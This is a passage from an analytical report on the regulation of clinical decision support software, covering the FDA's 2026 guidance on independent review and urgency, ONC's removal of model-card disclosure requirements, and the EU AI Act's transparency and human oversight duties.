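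4. **Independent review.** Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

The condition on inputs applies regardless of how readable the software's logic is. A program that interprets an ECG is a device even if it applies a few written criteria, and so is an image network even if it explains its outputs very well. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so exempt software may use it. By the same reasoning, software for the seizure score 2HELPS2B would pass this condition if a neurologist read the EEG and entered the findings.

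Repeated measurements can also count as a pattern. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. It generally does not treat routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters as a pattern, but in one of its examples it does treat hourly pulse and blood oxygen readings as a pattern.

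### What the software has to disclose

To satisfy the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians the following information in plain language:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- how the developer arrived at the recommendations, for example with an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning;
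- the data behind the method, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients;
- the results of studies that tested the method, including groups of patients for whom it is untested or unreliable.

The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The FDA allows developers to use another approach if it still enables independent review, but it makes no exception for complex or proprietary software.

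One of its examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure based on practice guidelines. The program names the guidelines, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information is missing from the record. A clinician would therefore get a trace and also a way to find the justification, which was missing from MYCIN's printouts. A notice about missing values would also help with scores such as 2HELPS2B, whose card does not distinguish absent findings from unrecorded ones.

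The FDA made the disclosures somewhat easier in its 2026 guidance. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* notes that the summary of the method now has to be only detailed enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. The FDA also warns developers against overloading clinicians with information and suggests putting what matters most to the decision first. This is sensible, but it leaves developers to judge what a clinician needs to know to disagree with their product.

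### Software that gives only one answer

The FDA interprets "recommendations" as options for a clinician to weigh. A list of treatments qualifies, ranked or not, but a specific diagnosis or an order to give one treatment does not. Short protocols fit this interpretation poorly because they usually end in a single answer.

The 2026 guidance therefore adds an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the agency would regulate it as a device.

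The guidance does not explain who decides that only one option is appropriate. Doctors can often choose between several antibiotics, so a developer could interpret the exception broadly. It is also unclear whether a list protects clinicians better than a single answer, since radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice more often when GPT-4 gave them five diagnoses.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

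Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the condition on recommendations. The FDA now considers urgency under the condition on independent review, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. The 6 January version still mentioned urgency at least once under the condition on recommendations, possibly by oversight, according to an article in the National Law Review. The FDA deleted that mention on 29 January, but several of its examples still cite both conditions together.

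In the guidance, the FDA links this change to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information adequately. The experiments only partly support this claim. A time limit made pathologists' wrong estimates worse, but a heavier workload did not lead to more prescribing errors. The FDA's simpler point, that nobody can review a recommendation without time to do so, is true regardless of the experiments. The agency also considers how automated the software is.

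The FDA's revised guidance moves urgency to another condition, but this has little effect on which products the agency regulates. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged and that the agency still has not explained when a decision is time-critical.

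The examples help show where the boundary lies. Software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for the exception for single answers, but the same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain can also qualify, unless it covers acute pain from an injury. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device. Software that uses daily measurements to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital is also a device, even though a doctor might have a day or more to respond, which suggests a fairly broad idea of urgency.

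### A guideline rule, a readable score and an opaque model

The table applies the guidance to several kinds of software. The FDA does not name most of these products, so the third column is an interpretation of the guidance.

| Software | Can a person read the calculation? | Probable treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert for warfarin with ibuprofen | Yes | Exempt | It can identify its source and both drugs |
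| Calculator for the stroke score CHADS₂ | Yes | Exempt or no enforcement | The decision is rarely urgent |
| NEWS2 with an automatic emergency alert | Yes | Device | Clinicians must respond at once |
| Opaque model suggesting follow-up after a mammogram report | No | Depends on its disclosures | Clinicians may not learn what influenced the advice |
| Network that reads chest X-rays | No | Device | It analyses an image |

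The drug alert is the easiest case. The FDA lists interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software, provided that they allow independent review. A warning that gives the two drugs, the reason they are dangerous together and the source of that information should meet this requirement.

Software that shows every step of its calculation may still be regulated as a medical device. For example, a nurse can easily recalculate the early warning score, which is the sum of seven numbers. But a total of 7 calls for an emergency review, and the nurse may not have time to check that the threshold and the oxygen scale suit the patient. Software that calculated the score and sent an alert in an American hospital would therefore probably be a device.

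Opaque models can qualify for the exemption, at least in principle. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods that a developer can describe, and nowhere requires a person to be able to repeat the calculation. Its example of an opaque model that fails is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the use is not urgent. The FDA gives three reasons for treating it as a device:

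- clinicians can't tell which information the program takes from the record and the radiologist's report;
- they don't know whether the developer tested it on separate data, or how the cases varied in features such as breast density and ethnicity;
- they get no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

### Can a clinician review advice by reading about its validation?

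Doctors review the basis for prescribing a drug by reading about its trials, and London argues that they should judge models the same way. On this view, a doctor who knows how a model performed, and on which patients, has reviewed the most important part of the basis for its recommendations. This information can also affect decisions about individual patients. A doctor could reasonably disregard a model when treating an 85-year-old if its developer had tested it only on people under 70.

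But validation results are the same for every patient they cover. If a developer reports that 30% of a tool's alerts are correct, a doctor knows that most alerts are false but can't tell from that figure whether a particular alert is. The pneumonia networks' validation results would not have warned a doctor about patients with asthma either.

The mammogram example suggests that the FDA would not accept information about data and validation alone, since the agency objects separately to the missing information about key variables. Elsewhere the FDA recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the patient. It does not explain how developers should identify an opaque model's key variables, or require the explanation to be faithful to the model. A chart of SHAP values or a language model's citation of a guideline might therefore satisfy the FDA's guidance, and the clinician could review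 a basis for the recommendation without learning what had produced it.

### Model cards in electronic health records

Until 2026, the American certification programme for electronic health records required similar disclosures. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme. It is voluntary, but Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays less to many providers that don't use certified records. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system.

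ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in December 2023, required certified records to support "source attributes", which are facts about how a decision support tool was made and tested. People often call a summary of these facts a model card. Predictive tools had 31 attributes in nine categories, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation*, including details of the tool's development, measures of its performance, and plans for maintaining and revalidating it. Developers of certified records also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. The deadline for these requirements was 31 December 2024, according to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023).

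ONC expected clinicians to use this information. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), it encouraged them to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" On 29 December 2025, it proposed to abolish the requirement in a rule called HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. ONC justified the change to decision support partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements as they were.

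ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria but keeps the proposed changes to decision support. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the final rule removes all source attribute requirements, for both written rules and predictive tools, and the risk management requirements for predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

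ONC relied partly on developers' reports of little engagement from clinical users, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The developers had an interest in this conclusion, since the rule reduces their costs. But their reports are plausible, since few doctors are likely to open a page of 31 facts while treating a patient.

Low use at the bedside is a weaker argument for withholding the information from hospitals. A committee choosing a sepsis model could read a model card once and see that the developer had never tested the model on patients like the hospital's, or that antibiotic orders were among its inputs. Hospitals can still ask for this information in their contracts, and Legal 500 advises them to review those agreements. A large hospital system can probably insist on it more easily than a small rural hospital. The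 FDA also still recommends disclosures for developers who want the exemption from device regulation.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, whether readable or opaque, and has no equivalent exemption for software that clinicians can review. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations and, where applicable, features that help to explain its output.

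Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. This applies especially to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as clinical decision support does. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

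The Act covers most medical AI through the EU's rules on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and those rules require an independent body to assess it before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs this assessment. The Act also lists some high-risk uses directly, including triaging emergency patients.

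A simple score may fall outside the Act even if it is a medical device. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, which seems to describe an early warning score calculator. But it includes systems that draw inferences from encoded expert knowledge, so a modern expert system like MYCIN might be covered.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses the Act lists directly and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would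 not apply to them directly.

The FDA treats automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions as a device instead of relying on the clinician's review. Under the AI Act, a person still oversees the system, and the developer must help that person stay aware of the bias. A warning in the instructions might meet this requirement, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

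### Will clinicians who can review advice do so?

The American exemption depends on whether the software is intended to enable review, so a developer can qualify even if no clinician reads the disclosures. The HTI-1 rule gave users access to the source attributes without requiring anyone to consult them. Article 14 likewise concerns what people are able to do, rather than what they actually do. The assumption behind all three is that clinicians who can review a recommendation usually will, but the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment followed 64% of false alerts even though a drug reference was one click away.

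Regulators could ask developers to test this assumption. The FDA already notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software allows independent review. If such a test checks only whether clinicians can find and understand the information, most of the students would presumably have passed. A more useful test would measure whether the disclosures help clinicians reject wrong advice in the time they normally have, without leading them to reject more correct advice.
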